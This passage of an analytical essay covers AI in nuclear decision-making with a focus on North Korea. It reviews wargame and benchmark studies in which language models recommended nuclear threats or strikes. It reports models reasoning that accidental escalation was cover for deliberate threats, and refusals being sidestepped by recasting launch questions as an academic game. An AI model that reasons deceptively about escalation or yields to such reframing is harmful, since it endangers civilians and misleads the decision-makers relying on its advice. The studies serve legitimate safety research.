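On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command (Ballawar 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). The resolution asks states to publish policies that keep these systems under human control. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. North Korea voted against, but so did the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel, so its vote is weak evidence of what Kim intends.

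These promises have practical limits. No two nuclear powers are negotiating how to define or verify human control, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were formally in control. The promises also don't cover delegation to humans, so a frightened submarine captain with launch authority and no working radio could launch without breaking any of them.

North Korea would concede little by making the same promise, because Kim already insists that he alone decides. He might still prefer not to, since the threat of an automatic strike deters attacks on him better if outsiders can't tell whether it is real. In 2017, Narang and Panda thought North Korea was unlikely to publish a nuclear doctrine because it benefited from this ambiguity. It passed its detailed nuclear law five years later, so Kim is evidently willing to give up some ambiguity when he sees a benefit.

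Vu proposes that any future nuclear agreement between North Korea, the United States and South Korea set out how the North guarantees that no machine can launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Kim refuses to discuss giving up weapons, but this clause wouldn't require him to, and it would protect him from a launch he didn't order. Compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to examine the command system, and Kim could hardly show them that without also showing them how to disable it.

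A promise that nobody can check may still have some value, because it gives North Korean officers and engineers an official reason to object to a fully automatic design. But Vu's clause would be more useful if it covered people too. North Korea could promise that loss of contact with Pyongyang would never be enough by itself to authorise a launch, whether the decision fell to a computer or an officer. In return, South Korea could stop publicising its plans to kill Kim while keeping the weapons those plans depend on.

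## What simulated nuclear crises found

Nobody can measure the probabilities in the calculations above, because no nuclear-armed state has ever used nuclear weapons against another. The only two wartime uses, in 1945, were against a country that had none. Researchers therefore simulate crises and record what people or AI models do in them. Wargames show how experts choose when nothing real is at stake, and survey experiments test how people judge a hypothetical threat. Games between models show how AI systems react to one another, and multiple-choice tests show what a model recommends and whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

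### Eight invented countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model run eight invented countries. For 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, while another model summarised the consequences. They tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

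The countries tended to build up their armed forces even after a calm start, and no model significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched one in about one or two of every thousand actions. For GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, the figure was about 7 per cent. It justified one attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

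Rivera and his co-authors see GPT-4-Base's results as a warning, because users can strip the safety training from a model. That matters for any state that runs downloaded models. But GPT-4-Base had also not been trained to follow instructions, so some of its launches may reflect incoherence more than aggression. A model that has lost only its refusals would probably behave better than GPT-4-Base did.

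The co-authors guess that models escalate because they learned from academic writing on international relations, which studies how conflicts grow more than how they subside. The co-authors haven't tested this.

### Experts and models in the same game

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare the models with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president in a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to respond after learning that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The models simulated teams in the same game, which offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

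GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. These counts somewhat overstate the agreement, since a match means only that a statistical test found no difference, and with 48 human teams the test could easily miss one. After a cautious first move, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in their second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of the simulated teams.

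The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to simulate the particular people around Kim Jong Un. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The top priority was protecting American lives, which may explain the increase.

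The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and this had no detectable effect on the teams' choices. Experts may not adjust their trust in a machine to its stated accuracy, but only about a dozen teams received each version of the briefing.

Even before chatbots, replacing players with computer models in American military wargames made the play more "rational" and nuclear use more common, according to a history cited by Lamparth and his co-authors. People answering hypothetical questions aren't very restrained either. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans put protecting American troops ahead of sparing millions of foreign civilians from a nuclear attack. It is therefore unfair to compare models in a game with leaders in real crises, who have all refrained from using nuclear weapons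 since 1945.

According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. The finding is directly relevant to North Korea's law on automatic strikes, but Kim's enemies couldn't see the automation that survey respondents take as given.

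### Twenty-one games between superpowers

Kenneth Payne of King's College London put AI models through a longer simulated crisis with the full range of nuclear options. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented superpowers modelled on those of the early Cold War, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army.

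On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on cities. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only that side learned that this was an accident.

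In the scenario closest to North Korea's position, a regime faces an enemy that is trying to overthrow it and has infiltrated its security services, and its leaders face prison or execution if they lose. The prompt pushes the model towards nuclear weapons by stating that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing near the deadline and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described in its written reasoning as limited to military targets. The accident rule turned them into an all-out nuclear war.

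Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The true figure may be lower, because he counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat and no one had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear use was much rarer per move than per game. The models made about 650 moves, and Payne lists 28 at this level, counting only those followed by another turn that showed the opponent's reply. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only once deliberately, when Gemini attacked on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been warned of an imminent enemy first strike.

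The threats usually did not make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which include warnings, and after 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional threats. They de-escalated after 14 or 18 per cent of actions at the level Payne counts as nuclear use (he gives both figures). No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground.

Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the evidence is better for the narrower claim that nuclear threats seldom force a retreat. His count of conditional threats records a failure when the opponent stays put, although a deterrent threat succeeds if the opponent goes no further. North Korea mostly makes threats to stop an attack, so the games are weak evidence of whether its threats work.

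The game's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A side could win by destroying the enemy's cities, unless both did so on the same turn. A real leader would have to expect retaliation from any surviving enemy forces, so Payne's results are weak evidence about how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

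His finding about deadlines is more useful. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against the other models and usually stopped well short of nuclear use. It won six of the eight games with a deadline and reached the nuclear-use level in all eight. The deadline may not be the whole reason, because those scenarios also described more frightening situations, and 21 games are too few to separate the two effects. Even so, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it far more cautious than it was under pressure.

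Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A side could have announced publicly that its move was a mistake, but in several cases the written reasoning instead described the accident as an advantage, either as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat or as a way to seem reckless. An adviser that reasons like this would make accidental escalation harder to stop.

### Real countries in 151 scenarios

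In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and Scale AI tested models on scenarios involving real countries. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control agreements, stopping another state's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build a bomb. Varying which country made the decision and adding extra sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 answers.

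In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, which could easily happen in a war in Korea. The model must recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The table gives the rates by country. Its last column is general background and doesn't come from the benchmark.

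| Country advised | Average rate of nuclear options | Range across the eight models | Declared position on using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 14–55% | Its law allows it |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9–35% | Keeps the option |
| Russia | 17% | 11–28% | Allows it in some cases |
| France | 17% | 9–27% | Keeps the option |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 8–22% | Keeps the option |
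| China | 12% | 6–20% | Promises not to |
| India | 11% | 6–16% | Promises not to, with exceptions |
| Israel | 11% | 7–18% | Doesn't confirm having nuclear weapons |
| United States | 10% | 6–13% | Keeps the option |

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Claude chose them slightly more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

Replacing the United States with North Korea raised the average rate of nuclear options by 21 percentage points, a larger effect than changing the wording of the prompts. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate by 8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The changes for the other five models were not statistically significant. When the added text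 mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5 points.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the prompts, some of the five runs recommended nuclear use and others did not. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

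### Why North Korea came out highest

The models may have learned a stereotype from English-language writing, which often portrays North Korea's leaders as reckless, and this may lead them to choose nuclear weapons when the country is named. Or they may have reasoned soundly. North Korea's law allows first use, and the country would lose a long conventional war against South Korea and the United States, so a nuclear threat is one of its few strong moves, and it makes such threats in reality.

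Declared policy explains only part of the pattern. The models chose nuclear options least often for the United States, even though it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first while China and India promise not to. Policy did have some influence, since a quarter of the answers given for China in a smaller follow-up test mentioned its promise.

Conventional strength fits the ranking better. The United States has the strongest conventional forces in the world and comes last, while North Korea and Pakistan both face stronger opponents and come first. This explains the ends of the table better than the middle, where France and Russia have the same rate.

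Results on the other topics suggest that the models draw on each country's record. When asked how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, they recommended the most forceful option in 22 per cent of answers for Israel, which has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 7 per cent for North Korea. On arms control, they refused cooperation about equally often for both countries, at 81 per cent for Israel and 82 per cent for North Korea. So the models don't treat North Korea as the most dangerous country on every question.

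The forced choice probably matters too, since four of the five options involve force or threats of it. When Jensen and his co-authors added "None of the above" for a sample of prompts, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly proposing to combine options or attach conditions. A short list may raise the rate for every country. It can't by itself explain a gap between countries given the same list, but it could widen the gap, because a weak state's conventional threats are less believable. A real North Korean government could also cut its hotlines, test a missile or ask Beijing to step in.

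Jensen and his co-authors decline to call the country differences bias, since that would require a neutral standard, and they collected no human answers. A follow-up could describe North Korea's forces and doctrine without naming it, and then name it but give it different forces. This would test whether the models are reasoning from the facts or repeating the country's reputation. If they are reasoning, the rate should follow the facts rather than the name. Until somebody runs that test, the direction of the result seems reasonable, but its size means little, because it ranges from 14 to 55 per cent depending on the model.

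### Relying on a model's advice

An American or South Korean planner might use a model to play Kim in an exercise. With GLM in the role, Kim would choose a nuclear option more than half the time, and with Claude about one time in seven, so the choice of model would in effect decide the conclusion. If the model exaggerated Kim's readiness to use nuclear weapons, planners might mistake ordinary launcher movements for strike preparations and press to attack first. If it understated his readiness, they might think it safe to strike his command bunkers.

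A North Korean officer could also ask a model for advice. Five of the eight models in the benchmark have published weights: DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM, Llama 4 and Qwen3. When advising North Korea, they recommended nuclear options in 20 to 55 per cent of answers. A compressed version of Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters, would fit on eight of the old P100 cards named in North Korean papers.

On about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation prompts, repeating the question would have been enough to get both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation. A staff officer who disliked the first answer could ask again and present whichever one suited his argument as the computer's advice. Kim would still make the decision, as would the leaders who have pledged to keep humans in control, but those pledges don't cover who drafts the options.

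A model's advice can also depend on the language of the prompt. Jensen and his co-authors wrote all their prompts in English, while a North Korean officer would probably use Korean. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same invented crisis, with the same nine rounds of history, and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals therefore offer little protection against an officer who rewords the question.

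The speed of these models could also do harm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that leaders in a crisis often need to slow down until calmer judgment prevails. A model that supplies a confident plan within seconds makes that harder, especially if the plan is a nuclear threat.

None of these studies observed North Korean officers or tested a model that North Korea had adapted. Its engineers could fine-tune a downloaded model on the state's own military texts, which might make it more cautious or more aggressive. Defectors who served in the North Korean army may be the nearest available substitute for its officers. If they and other Korea specialists answered the benchmark's escalation scenarios, researchers could at least check whether 31 per cent is high or low.
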